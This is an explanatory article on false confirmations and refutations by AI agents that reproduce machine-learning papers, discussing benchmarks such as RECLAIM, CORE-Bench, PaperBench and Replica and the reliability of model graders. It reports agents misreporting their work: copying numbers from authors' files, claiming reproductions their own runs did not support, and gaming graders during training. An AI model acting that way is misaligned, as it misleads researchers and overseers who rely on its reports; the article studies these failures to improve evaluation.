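# False confirmations and false refutations by AI agents that reproduce machine-learning papers

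## What counts as a wrong verdict on a paper?

A reproduction agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that runs commands, writes code and launches experiments to try to obtain a paper's reported result again. In machine learning, that result is usually a number, such as the share of examples a model gets right when tested on data it wasn't trained on. The agent then gives a verdict on whether the result holds. The verdict is wrong if the agent confirms a result that does not hold or rejects one that does.

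Machine-learning papers were hard to reproduce long before agents tried. In 2019 Edward Raff reported attempts to reproduce 255 papers without the authors' code, of which 162 succeeded (recounted in Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, *RECLAIM*, 2026). Agents now produce research too, and outsiders often cannot check it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 autonomous research systems and found that 83% came with released code, but only 38% with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. One response is to have agents do the checking. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), a public challenge held in July and August, invited people to have their coding agents try to reproduce papers from a large machine-learning conference and to publish a logbook of what happened.

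### From the paper to the verdict

RECLAIM, a benchmark of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, covers the whole process of reproducing a result. The agent receives the paper's source text, links to any released materials, a limit on computing time, and one target number. It has to search the paper for the settings that produced that number. It then installs the software, downloads code and data, tests the scoring script on a small part of the data, runs the full experiment, and compares its result with the reported one. The tolerance, or how far apart the two numbers may be, is agreed on before the run. The agent then writes a report with one of four verdicts: reproduced, partly reproduced, not reproduced, or could not run. A separate model, the auditor, grades the attempt after reading the logs and outputs.

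Any of these steps can fail with little sign of it. In one run that Salunkhe and colleagues describe, installing the original paper's code replaced the GPU version of a software library with a CPU-only version, and only one line among dozens in the installation log showed the change. In another, the experiment crashed but still returned the exit code for success. Both agents noticed, but an agent that missed either problem might have blamed the paper.

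People mean at least three things by checking a result:

- Rerunning is executing the authors' own code on their own data.
- Rebuilding is writing the method afresh from the paper's description.
- Testing on new data is asking whether the finding holds on observations that the original study did not use.

Official definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" are inconsistent. The US National Academies use "reproducibility" for work with the original data and code and "replicability" for studies that gather new data, as quoted in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020). The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computing, at first used the two words differently and later swapped them, according to *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023). Agents mostly rerun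 and rebuild existing work. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), who work on social science, list eleven automated systems, including their own, and only one of them, also for social science, tests findings on new data.

A result is sound if a competent and faithful reproduction would obtain it within the tolerance. Whether a reproduction obtains it can depend on whether the checker reruns the original code or rebuilds the method from the paper. If the original scoring script has a bug that inflates accuracy, a rerun will give the inflated number and a rebuild will give a lower one. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* raises this possibility as a reason not to rely on the authors' code. A verdict of "reproduced" after a rerun therefore establishes that the code yields the number, but not that the method as described does. A checker has to decide in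 advance which of these two claims to test.

### The two errors and their rates

If every result were either sound or not, and every verdict either "reproduced" or "not reproduced", four outcomes would be possible.

| Verdict | The result is sound | The result is not sound |
|---|---|---|
| "Reproduced" | Correct confirmation | **False confirmation** |
| "Not reproduced" | **False refutation** | Correct refutation |

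A false confirmation is the verdict "reproduced" on a result that is not sound. A false refutation is the verdict "not reproduced", or "falsified", on a result that is sound. Each has its own rate, with its own denominator:

- False confirmation rate = unsound results that the agent called reproduced ÷ all unsound results that it checked.
- False refutation rate = sound results that the agent called not reproduced ÷ all sound results that it checked.

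An agent can have a low false-refutation rate and a high false-confirmation rate, or the reverse. For example, an agent that always returns "reproduced" never makes a false refutation but confirms every unsound result. The probability that a particular "reproduced" verdict is wrong depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of sound results among those checked.

Measuring the rates of false confirmation and false refutation requires a ground truth, an independent answer about each result to compare with the agent's verdict. This can come from an expert's reproduction report or from a deliberate obstacle, such as removing a dataset so that the experiment cannot be run. Most papers come with neither, which is the main reason direct measurements of the two rates are scarce.

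The verdict "partly reproduced" has no cell in the table. It may mean that the agent reproduced all but one part of a claim, or that it ran the right experiment but got a result that fell short of the paper's. Whoever computes the rates has to assign the verdict to a cell and disclose which one.

### Inconclusive verdicts

An inconclusive verdict states that the attempt does not settle the claim, which is different from refuting it. In one logbook from the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, a claim about what happens when a model goes through a certain kind of training is marked "inconclusive" because the agent could only query a finished model. Small-scale attempts are a similar case. Hugging Face instructs agents to label a reduced run "toy" and not to present it as a full reproduction.

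Inconclusive verdicts complicate the arithmetic. Take an invented batch of 100 results, 80 sound and 20 not:

| Verdict | 80 sound results | 20 unsound results |
|---|---|---|
| "Reproduced" | 60 | 5 |
| "Not reproduced" | 12 | 11 |
| Inconclusive | 8 | 4 |

By the definitions above, the false refutation rate is 12 in 80, or 15%, and the false confirmation rate is 5 in 20, or 25%. Excluding inconclusive cases from the denominators raises these rates to about 17% and 31%. Either convention is acceptable, but rates from studies that use different conventions are not comparable. Studies also need to report the share of inconclusive verdicts, because an agent that answered "inconclusive" every time would have zero for both error rates but be useless.

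An agent can also give up on a claim it could have tested. Salunkhe and colleagues screened their papers for missing code, data and weights before the benchmark began, so they give no credit to an agent that reports something essential as unavailable. Outside a benchmark, nobody has done that screening, and such a report may be correct.

### Unsupported confirmations

Some agents report that they reproduced a result when their own run did not produce it. This is an unsupported confirmation, even if the result is sound.

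A run in RECLAIM shows how a false confirmation can happen without any copying. The paper concerned a method for planning routes, and the target was a gap of 3.25% from the best solution, measured with one optional component switched off. The released script had a common bug that made it read the typed word "False" as true, so the component stayed on no matter what the agent typed. The agent, running on the model Qwen3.6-27B, worked this out, but one step later it wrote that it was running exactly the configuration without the component. It then reported the result as reproduced at 2.86%, which matches the row of the paper's table with the component on. The 3.25% may well be right, but the agent never measured it.

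Copying is a more blatant form of false confirmation. Authors often release result files along with their code, and an agent can read the number there. Salunkhe and colleagues don't count this as reproduction, because such a file "would return the same number even if the paper's number were wrong". In 9 of their 400 attempts, the main failure was that the agent ran the experiment, missed the target, found a passing number in the authors' files and reported that number instead.

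A confirmation can be unsupported, false, or both. If an agent copies a paper's number instead of running the experiment, its confirmation is unsupported, and it is also false if the number is unsound. When the number is sound, the confirmation is true but useless as a check, because the agent would have given it either way. An agent that reruns a faulty scoring script has logs to support its verdict of "reproduced", but that verdict is false under a standard that tests the method as described.

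An auditor needs the agent's logs to find unsupported confirmations, but finding false ones requires knowing whether the paper's claims are true. Researchers who have only the logs can therefore count unsupported confirmations accurately and still be unable to give a false confirmation rate.

### One paper and four agents

Suppose a paper reports 79% accuracy, the result is sound, and 71% is outside the tolerance. (RECLAIM includes a similar real case, a method called SharpZO with a reported 79.42% on a set of satellite images.) Four agents try to reproduce the result.

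| What the agent did | Right verdict | If it says "reproduced" | If it says "not reproduced" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the experiment and measured 79% | Reproduced | Correct | False refutation |
| Copied 79% from a released file | Inconclusive | Unsupported confirmation | False refutation |
| Measured 71% because of a bug in its own code | Inconclusive | Unsupported confirmation | False refutation |
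| Ran out of time before any number appeared | Inconclusive | Unsupported confirmation | False refutation |

The agent with the bug has the hardest time recognizing its error. The agent that copied can know that it copied, and the one that ran out of time can see that it has no number. But a result produced by an undetected bug looks just like a real failure to reproduce the paper, so "not reproduced" will seem like the honest verdict.

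An agent can test its code against something else in the paper before trusting it. Salunkhe and colleagues describe an agent, running on MiniMax-M2.7, that rebuilt a method and reached 40.82% against a target of 65.9%. It had also rebuilt the paper's baseline, the standard method that the new one is meant to beat, and got 54.21% where the paper has 61.4%. Since the baseline fell short without the new method, the shortfall points to the agent's setup and makes the final miss very weak evidence against the method. The agent carried on with the same baseline despite this warning.

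If the 79% is instead unsound and a competent reproduction would give 71%, the agent that copied 79% and says "reproduced" has made a confirmation that is both unsupported and false. The agent with the bug says "not reproduced" and is right by luck. A scorer who compares verdicts with the truth without reading the logs will credit that agent with a correct refutation.

### When the agent fails and when the paper fails

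"The paper does not reproduce" is a claim about what competent attempts in general would find. An agent's failed attempt justifies that claim only after somebody has ruled out the agent's own mistakes, faults in the released code, differences in data and settings, and ordinary variation from run to run.

RECLAIM's grades apply only to the agent's run. Its auditor is instructed, "You are not judging whether the paper is true", and its grade of "not reproduced" covers an agent that ran out of time as well as one that measured a wrong number. It would therefore be a mistake to count that grade as a refutation of the paper. In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment but got a result outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues write that they cannot separate agent error from chance and hardware differences in these cases, because no human reproduced the same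 papers on the same machines.

In one of the 76, the agent measured 39% on a set of arithmetic word problems where the paper reports about 46%. The released file held 200 test problems, though the paper describes 300, and the agent stopped after using one of its 32 hours of computing time. The fault could lie with the paper, the file or the agent. The agent claimed only a partial reproduction, which seems about right.

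A paper's finding can be correct even when its released code has a bug. For another paper in RECLAIM, the reported score depended on a setting of 0.9, but the released training script didn't pass that value on, so the program used 0.5 without any error message. An agent that ran the script as released would have run a different experiment from the one in the paper. The agent in this case fixed the line and averaged 98.90 over five runs, compared with the reported 98.89.

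Separate attempts on one claim can also end in opposite verdicts. In the Hugging Face challenge, an automated judge marks each claim using the evidence in an attempt's logbook. A commenter replying to ProCreations, a participant, counted 405 claims that the judge had marked "verified" in one logbook and "falsified" in another. On one mathematical claim, an agent tested the exact boundary value named in the claim and found that the claim failed there. Another agent tested mostly values away from the boundary, where the claim held, and attributed a near-boundary miss to slow convergence. Nobody seems to have checked the commenter's count. If it is right, at least one of the two verdicts on each claim is wrong, unless the claim can be read in two ways, but the count doesn't show which verdict is wrong.

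## What do reproduction benchmarks measure, and how reliable are their graders?

Most published figures about reproduction agents are success rates on benchmarks, meaning the share of a fixed set of tasks that an agent completes. These rates do not measure how often agents falsely confirm or falsely refute papers, because a benchmark task usually ends with a number or a folder of code rather than a verdict on the paper. What a success rate implies about verdicts depends on which papers the benchmark's builders chose and how they score the attempts.

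### CORE-Bench and the missing unsound papers

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) has 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The papers came from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish code packaged with the data and software it needs. The team started with 5,090 packages and kept only those whose code ran in under 45 minutes, gave nearly the same results every time, and worked on the team's own machines.

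Each paper supplied three tasks, one at each difficulty level. At the easiest level, the agent receives the output of a finished run and only has to find the right values in it. At the middle level, it gets instructions for rebuilding the software environment. At the hardest level, it gets the code, the data and a README file, and must install everything and work out which command to run.

The agent then answers questions about the output, such as what test accuracy a neural network reached after ten rounds of training. It passes only if every answer is right. Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times by hand and accept any number within the range expected for another run, given those three results. The benchmark therefore grades answers against the code's output, not the number printed in the paper.

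In September 2024, the best agent passed 60% of CORE-Bench's easiest tasks and 21% of its hardest. Siegel and colleagues already knew that all 90 papers in the benchmark reproduced. They "did not see a need to include irreproducible papers" because they wanted to measure whether agents can run code. That is reasonable for their purpose, but without unsound results CORE-Bench can't be used to measure a false confirmation rate, since an agent that declared every paper reproduced would always be right.

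CORE-Bench scores put an upper limit on an agent's false refutation rate if the agent confirms every sound result it recovers. If it calls all the other sound results refuted, the rate is the share it failed to recover, which would be 79% for the best agent of 2024 on the hardest level. If it calls them inconclusive, the rate is zero. The true rate lies between these, depending on which verdict the agent gives when it fails, and CORE-Bench doesn't require a verdict.

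### After saturation

By 2026 the leading agents were close to a perfect score on CORE-Bench. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined the agents' logs on the 45 hardest test tasks and found 15 errors in the tasks, including wrong reference answers and tasks that no agent could solve. It also found 20 tasks in which an agent could read the right answer from a file that was there before it ran anything. If an agent did this and then said "reproduced", that would be an unsupported confirmation, but CORE-Bench would have scored it as a success. Most of these problems had gone unnoticed because weaker agents rarely got far enough to run into them.

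Nadgir and colleagues repaired the benchmark and ended up with 39 tasks. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 passed all 39, and several others passed 38. By the formula above, their false refutation rates on these papers could be at most 0% and 3%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the perfect score extends down to 91%, which allows a false refutation rate of up to 9%. The team also tested 12 agents on 19 new tasks, mostly from engineering and physics. Two agents passed all 19, and the rest scored between 84% and 95%.

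A model's score depends heavily on its scaffold, the program that gives it tools and manages its steps. GPT-5.4 passed 95% of the repaired tasks in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 51% in the older CORE-Agent scaffold. Its false refutation rate could therefore be as high as 5% in Codex and 49% in CORE-Agent.

Nadgir and colleagues also classified the failures of ten combinations of model and scaffold. Of 390 attempts, 56 failed, so the false refutation rate is at most 14%. In 24 of the 56, the agent ran out of time or gave up without an answer, so "inconclusive" would be the obvious verdict. If agents gave that verdict in those 24 cases and reported the other 32 as refutations, the rate would be 8%.

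The most common failure, with 18 cases, was reporting the wrong quantity or miscalculating the right one. In one, GPT-5.4 calculated all four scores for a study of drug sensitivity and then picked the wrong one. These cases are a bigger methodological concern than the timeouts because, like undetected bugs, they look like real failures of the paper.

In repeated runs, five agents passed 93% of the time on average but gave an average confidence of only 32%. No agent's stated confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than guessing would. A rule such as "ignore refutations below 50% confidence" would therefore discard correct and incorrect refutations alike.

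Nadgir and colleagues also had five people reproduce results from 20 machine-learning and social-science papers, with and without an agent. Without the agent, they took about 2.1 times as long. The team had no ground truth for these papers, so the experiment measured speed but not whether the reproductions were correct.

### What happens when the code is missing

Success rates drop when agents have to write code as well as run it. To build the AutoExperiment benchmark, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025, *From Reproduction to Replication*) took four machine-learning papers that other researchers had already replicated and deleted functions from the papers' code. The agent has to rewrite the functions using the paper, run the experiments, and get within 5% of the original code's results. The best agent passed 36.5% of the tasks with one function missing and 9.6% with two. With five missing, most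 agents passed almost none.

These models were from early 2025, and current ones would surely do better, but the comparison is still informative because the papers were equally sound in every condition. Deleting a second function raised the upper limit on the best agent's false refutation rate from about 64% to 90%. A false refutation rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of what the agent was given.

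### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent one of 20 papers from the ICML 2024 conference, plus clarifications from the paper's authors. The agent must write all the code from scratch, without looking at the authors' code, and submit a folder with a script that runs all the experiments. The evaluators run this script on a fresh machine, which helps them distinguish results the code produces from numbers the agent typed in.

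The 20 papers are far from a random sample. The team dropped papers that needed several machines, closed models or new data from people, and papers that gave too little detail to follow. It wrote to 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help. This selection favours sound results, although a detailed description does not guarantee that a result holds.

PaperBench has a long rubric for each paper, which its team wrote with one of the paper's authors. The rubric is a tree that starts with the whole replication and divides it into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. A submission passes or fails each of these smallest requirements, and every larger requirement gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it. If a larger requirement is divided into two with weights of 3 and 1, and the submission meets only the first, the larger requirement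 scores 75%.

There are 8,316 of these smallest requirements across the 20 papers, and they come in three types:

- 3,674 concern whether the code looks like a correct implementation.
- 4,076 concern whether a particular experiment ran.
- 566 concern whether a result matches the paper.

Only about 7% of the requirements are about results. Results can count for more than 7% of the final score because the requirements are weighted, but a submission can still earn many points without matching a single number. A score of 21% therefore doesn't mean that the agent reproduced 21% of the findings. The rubric also treats the paper's result as the right answer. If that result were unsound, an agent that did everything correctly and honestly reported a different number would lose points.

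In April 2025, the best agent in the main test, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. A different setup that stopped o1 from ending its run early raised its score to 24.4%. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by machine-learning PhD students and graduates scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6%.

Agents have improved a lot since then, but partial credit still makes them look better at reproducing papers than they are. PaperBenchX, a separate benchmark from the company UniPat AI, has 93 tasks in 12 scientific fields and uses specialist software such as antenna simulators, so it is only indirect evidence about machine learning. *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点* (黄, 2026) reports that the best agent, running GPT-6 Astra, averaged 59% but reached the 90% bar for a full reproduction on only 13 tasks. In one task, it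 wrote a key dimension of a phone antenna into a settings file, but the dimension never reached the model that the software simulated. The simulation still finished normally, and the hours of logs looked clean. An agent that then blamed the paper for the mismatch in results would have made a false refutation.

### How many wrong grades does an F1 of 0.83 allow?

Grading one PaperBench submission takes an expert tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues used a language model instead. The model is given the paper, one requirement and the most relevant files from the submission, and marks the requirement as pass or fail. To check this grader, the team built a second test, JudgeEval, which compares its grades with human grades on partial replications of five papers. With o3-mini, the grader got an F1 score of 0.83 and cost about $66 per submission. With GPT-4o-mini, it got 0.59, and random guessing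 got 0.49.

F1 combines two other measures:

- Precision is the share of the grader's passes that are correct.
- Recall is the share of the requirements actually met that the grader passes.

A grader's F1 score is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is its precision and *R* is its recall. The score is closer to the lower of the two when they differ. For example, a grader with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 has an F1 of 0.64.

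F1 does not count the requirements a grader correctly marks as failed, so two graders with the same F1 can make very different numbers of mistakes, depending on how many requirements the work met. The table shows an invented rubric of 1,000 requirements and a grader whose precision and recall are both 0.83.

| Requirements met | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed | Total wrong grades | Share of unmet requirements that pass |
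|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 | 17 | 34 | 2% |
| 500 | 85 | 85 | 170 | 17% |
| 800 | 136 | 136 | 272 | 68% |

The last column is the grader's equivalent of a false confirmation rate. It runs from 2% to 68% while F1 stays at 0.83, so F1 alone isn't enough to tell how often a grader passes bad work.

On JudgeEval, the o3-mini grader's accuracy, the share of all its grades that were right, was also 0.83, so about 17 in 100 were wrong. At that rate, grading one submission for each of the 20 papers would produce around 1,400 wrong grades. Some of these cancel out in the final score, since a wrong pass on one requirement offsets a wrong fail on another of equal weight, but a wrong grade can still mislead a reader who wants to know whether a particular result was reproduced.

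The grader's 17% rate of wrongly passing unmet requirements probably doesn't apply to every submission. If it did, even a submission that met no requirements would score about 17%, but agents running on o3-mini averaged 2.6%. That is partly because a submission without the required script automatically fails everything except the code requirements. Still, the grader seems to wrongly pass unmet requirements less often on very weak work than on the half-finished replications in JudgeEval.

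Scores also depend on the grading model. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) covers much newer agents, including ones running Claude Opus 4.6. But its PaperBench grader is GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the five models in JudgeEval, so its scores on that benchmark are not comparable with those from 2025.

### Newer tests of model graders

Better models make better graders. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models as graders on 2,458 items. Each item pairs one requirement with an agent's long research report or coding log. Two groups of people labelled every item separately and agreed on 90.4% of them. The team settled the rest by going back to the evidence.

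Peng and colleagues score graders by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met requirements that the grader passes and the share of unmet requirements that it fails. The best model on research reports scored 94.7%, and the best on coding logs scored 89.4%. Human labels from before the team settled disagreements scored 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on logs when compared with the final labels. The top graders are thus about as reliable as trained people working alone.

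A grader with a balanced accuracy of 89.4% can still wrongly pass many requirements when a submission fails most of them. Suppose that a submission meets 200 of 1,000 requirements and that the grader has the same error rate on met and unmet requirements. It would correctly pass about 179 of the 200 met requirements and wrongly pass about 85 of the 800 unmet ones, so about a third of its passes would be wrong.

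The graders made two main kinds of mistakes. They wrongly passed work that had only partial evidence, and they wrongly failed work by adding conditions that the requirement didn't contain. On coding logs, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more lenient. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was lenient too.

The three models' mistakes overlapped by an average of only 16% on reports and 21% on coding logs, so having two of them grade the same work and sending disagreements to a person should catch many errors. Asking one model several times is less useful. Peng and colleagues found that most of the gain came within three to five votes, since repetition can't fix a mistake that the model makes every time. Putting four or five coding requirements into one request lowered every tested model's score, often by ten points or more, but checking requirements one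 at a time is expensive when a rubric has hundreds of them.

Some recent results are better still. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a GPT-5.5 grader agreed with a person on 96% of 941 decisions about whether agents had followed written instructions for a task. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) reports similar agreement, 97%, for a grader running DeepSeek V4 Flash. But *TraceDance* (2026) describes a panel of model graders with a recall of 60.7% and a precision of 44.7%, so people rejected more than half of the work that the panel passed. After a correction for chance, the panel still agreed with people at least as well as the people agreed with each other, which suggests that human labels are also an unreliable ground truth on tasks like these.

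Whether model graders are more generous or stricter than people seems to depend on the model and the task. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), the most common disagreement was a model giving full marks where people gave half. GPT-5.4, however, was strict on coding logs.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) summarizes a study by Mohammadi (2026) in which model graders found only 45% of the defects in an agent's steps when its final answer was correct. This is the most worrying figure for reproduction, because an agent that confirms a sound result without support has a correct final answer but defective steps.

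Fixed rules can also misgrade runs. The same review describes a test on 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents, in which rule-based scoring missed successes that experts recognized. Some graders, such as RECLAIM's auditor, can open files and use tools to gather evidence. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that such graders are not consistently better than graders without these abilities. However, most of the comparisons test how well graders judge which answer people prefer, so they provide little information about how well graders find evidence in a log.

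### Training an agent against its grader

Grader errors matter more when the grades are also used to train the agent. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) presents Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers in machine learning and its scientific applications. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one results figure removed and has an hour and a share of one GPU to recreate the figure. If the full experiment is too large, the agent is supposed to run a faithful smaller version.

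Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure. GPT-5.5 then grades the attempt. It has ten minutes, can see the original figure, and can run the agent's code again. It gives a score from 0 to 1 on each of five points:

- how closely the new figure matches the original
- how well the attempt supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
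- how well the agent used its computing time
- whether it acted with scientific integrity

The average is the agent's reward. The agent, Faraday, is a fairly small model that directs a larger coding model. It attempted each task eight times during training, and the training made the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The same grader scored the trained agent above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, which Faraday had trained on, and on 60% of the scientific tasks, which it hadn't.

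To test whether people agree with the grader, Falck and colleagues had 20 researchers rank small sets of attempts from best to worst. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order is (1 + tau) / 2.

| Comparison | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
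|---|---|---|
| Grader and a person | 0.19 | about 60% |
| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| Two runs of the grader | 0.66 | 83% |

Random ordering would give 50%. Agreement on ordinary tasks is probably higher than these numbers, because the team deliberately picked tasks on which their grader disagreed most with a simpler one. In the table, the grader agreed with itself far more than with people, which shows that a grader can be consistent without being right.

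In a second study, people looked at 41 Faraday attempts that the grader had rated well above those of the other two agents. They preferred Faraday's attempt to both others in 29 cases, which is clearly better than chance. In the other 12, they did not, despite the grader's much higher rating. Falck and colleagues point out that because the attempts were selected for their high ratings, the study can't show whether people prefer Faraday's work on average.

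Training can make a grader's mistakes more frequent if the grader makes them consistently. The team averaged three grades for every attempt, which reduces the noise from random errors but doesn't remove mistakes that the grader makes every time. Suppose one shortcut always fools the grader, and 5% of attempts use it. Those attempts earn high rewards, so the agent learns to use the shortcut more often. Once 40% of attempts use it, the grader is wrong on 40% of attempts instead of 5%, even though the grader hasn't changed, so its accuracy before training does not predict its accuracy afterwards.

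Some evidence suggests that graders shape agents in this way. In experiments with agents that operate phone apps, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that training against better graders produced better agents. The signs for Faraday are fairly good. Falck and colleagues read the attempts where it had its largest leads and found that it had built the mechanism described in the paper, while other agents had typed in the expected outcome. They also hid the rubric from Faraday during training, which makes the rubric harder to game. They leave open whether this kind of training will prevent gaming at a larger scale, and the 12 attempts that people didn't prefer would be a good place to look for gaming.

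Even if the grader never made a mistake, two of its five scores would still reward agreement with the paper. An honest attempt to reproduce an unsound result would probably lose points on both, though the integrity score would reward its honesty. Replica has no set of papers with known unsound results, so it can't show which effect is stronger. Falck and colleagues don't treat Faraday's failures as evidence against the papers, and say it failed on several results they are confident are sound.

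## How well do agents' own verdicts match what they ran?

RECLAIM comes closer than the other benchmarks to measuring unsupported confirmations, because every agent has to give a verdict and a separate model, the auditor, checks it against the logs. The agents claimed 128 reproductions. The auditor confirmed 73, including some runs whose agents had not claimed success, so more than 55 of the agents' claims were not confirmed.

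### How RECLAIM works

Salunkhe and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,000 NeurIPS 2025 papers and had a model look for each paper's code, data and weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). They removed papers that the model could not classify, that had no experiments, or that lacked something essential, which left 620. They then checked a pool of 200 by hand and selected 100, in three tiers:

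- Run (34 papers): the authors released code, data and weights, so the agent only has to run them.
- Retrain (33 papers): the weights are missing, so the agent has to train the model before testing it.
- Reimplement (33 papers): the code is missing, so the agent has to write the method from the paper.

The target for each paper is the experiment that needs the least computing while still supporting the paper's main claim. For 62 papers, the agent has to match a number within the paper's stated tolerance, or within 5% if there is none. Most of the other targets require the agent to beat a baseline or pass a threshold. The computing budget is at most 96 hours on an H100, a powerful GPU.

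Four agents attempted each paper once, for a total of 400 runs. The average run cost about $12, and the cost per confirmed reproduction was $66. In failed attempts, agents used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so they usually stopped long before they had to.

The auditor runs on Claude Sonnet 5 and treats every claim in the agent's report as unverified. It traces each number to the command that produced it and can recompute scores from saved outputs, but it does not rerun the experiment. It scores each run from 0 to 10, and a run needs at least 8 to count as reproduced. If the agent presents a copied number as its own measurement, the run gets 0.

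| Agent's model | Run | Retrain | Reimplement | Confirmed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% | 27 of 100 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 26% | 27% | 15% | 23 of 100 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 18% | 6% | 13 of 100 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% | 10 of 100 |

### How many claims were unsupported?

Agents were told that an auditor would trace every number, and that an honest "not reproduced" was better than an unsupported "reproduced". MiniMax-M2.7 still claimed 43 reproductions, while the auditor confirmed 10 of its runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash erred in the other direction, claiming 19 reproductions while the auditor confirmed 27 of its runs.

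Salunkhe and colleagues don't publish a table that pairs each claim with its audit result. The ten runs that the auditor confirmed for MiniMax might not all be among the 43 that MiniMax claimed. The totals do, however, give a minimum number of unsupported claims:

1. MiniMax had 10 confirmed runs. Even if it claimed all of them, the other 33 of its 43 claims (77%) were unsupported.
2. DeepSeek had more confirmed runs than claims, so all 19 of its claims could be supported. At least 8 of its 27 confirmed runs must then have gone unclaimed.
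3. Qwen and Muse Spark made the remaining 66 claims between them and had 36 confirmed runs, so at least 30 of their claims were unsupported.
4. Adding 33, 0 and 30 gives at least 63 unsupported claims out of 128, or 49%.

| Agent's model | Claimed | Confirmed | Unsupported claims, at least | Confirmed but unclaimed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43 | 10 | 33 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 27 | 0 | 8 |
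| Qwen3.6-27B and Muse Spark 1.2 | 66 | 36 | 30 | 0 |
| All four | 128 | 73 | 63 | 8 |

At least 63 claims were unsupported, and the real number could be well above that. Subtracting 73 from 128 gives 55, which is too low because 8 of DeepSeek's confirmed runs cannot correspond to any claim. Matching the reports to the audit grades in the team's released run records would give an exact count.

None of this gives a false confirmation rate, because RECLAIM has no independent evidence about which of its papers' results are sound.

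The 8 unclaimed reproductions are weak evidence of false refutations. Of the 396 runs that started, 37 ended without a readable verdict, and all 8 could be among them. Agents could also answer "partly reproduced", and a cautious agent that landed 4% from the target might well have done so, because agents saw the target number but not the default 5% tolerance.

### How much could auditor errors change the count?

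Three people also divided up the 396 runs and graded them without seeing the auditor's grades. The auditor's "reproduced" verdicts had an F1 of 0.82 against the human grades. Only one person graded each run, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed.

Salunkhe and colleagues don't report how many runs the human graders accepted, but the F1 score limits what that number could be. The score is twice the number of runs that both the auditor and the graders accepted, divided by the sum of the auditor's 73 accepted runs and the graders' total. If the graders also accepted 73, they and the auditor both accepted about 60 of the same runs, and each accepted about 13 that the other rejected. The graders' judgments would then support at most 73 of the 128 claims, leaving at least 55 (43%) unsupported.

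In the case most favourable to the agents, people accepted all 73 of the auditor's confirmed runs plus 32 more, and agents had claimed all 32. At most 65 claims match the auditor's confirmations, so at most 97 would be supported, leaving at least 31 (24%) unsupported. I would not treat 49% as a firm minimum, but auditor error can't account for all the overclaiming.

The auditor seems too strict in places. In one attempt, the DeepSeek agent tested the paper's released object-detection model and got 46.3, matching the paper exactly. The original scoring program had run out of memory, so the agent rewrote part of it and showed that the new version gave the same results on 3,000 images. The auditor still gave the run 4 out of 10, because the target described training the model and the agent had trained nothing. But RECLAIM instructs agents to test a released model rather than retrain it when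 that test gives the headline result, so a reasonable person could have accepted this run.

Some confirmed runs support the paper's claim less than their grade suggests. One paper proposes a change to the layers of a language model and reports that it lowers perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 26.73 to 25.76. The DeepSeek agent found that a naming mismatch in the released code kept the change from taking effect. It fixed the mismatch and measured 24.93 with the change and 25.07 without it. The auditor confirmed the reproduction and noted that the gap had narrowed.

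The improvement in that run was 0.14, compared with 0.97 in the paper. Under a 5% tolerance, the paper's baseline of 26.73 would have counted as a match for the target of 25.76. An agent that never fixed the code could therefore have trained a model without the proposed change, matched the target, and reported success. If a paper claims a difference between two conditions, a checker needs to test that difference.

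### Mistakes that can look like success

A language model assigned each run one main outcome or failure. Four of the failure types are likely causes of unsupported confirmations, because they can leave the agent with a plausible number from the wrong source. DeepSeek and Muse Spark are the stronger pair of agents by average audit score.

| Main failure | All 400 pairs | Stronger pair | Weaker pair |
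|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt the method but didn't check it | 63 | 20 | 43 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 | 19 | 27 |
| Measured the wrong model, dataset or other artifact | 38 | 21 | 17 |
| Reported a number from the authors' files | 9 | 4 | 5 |

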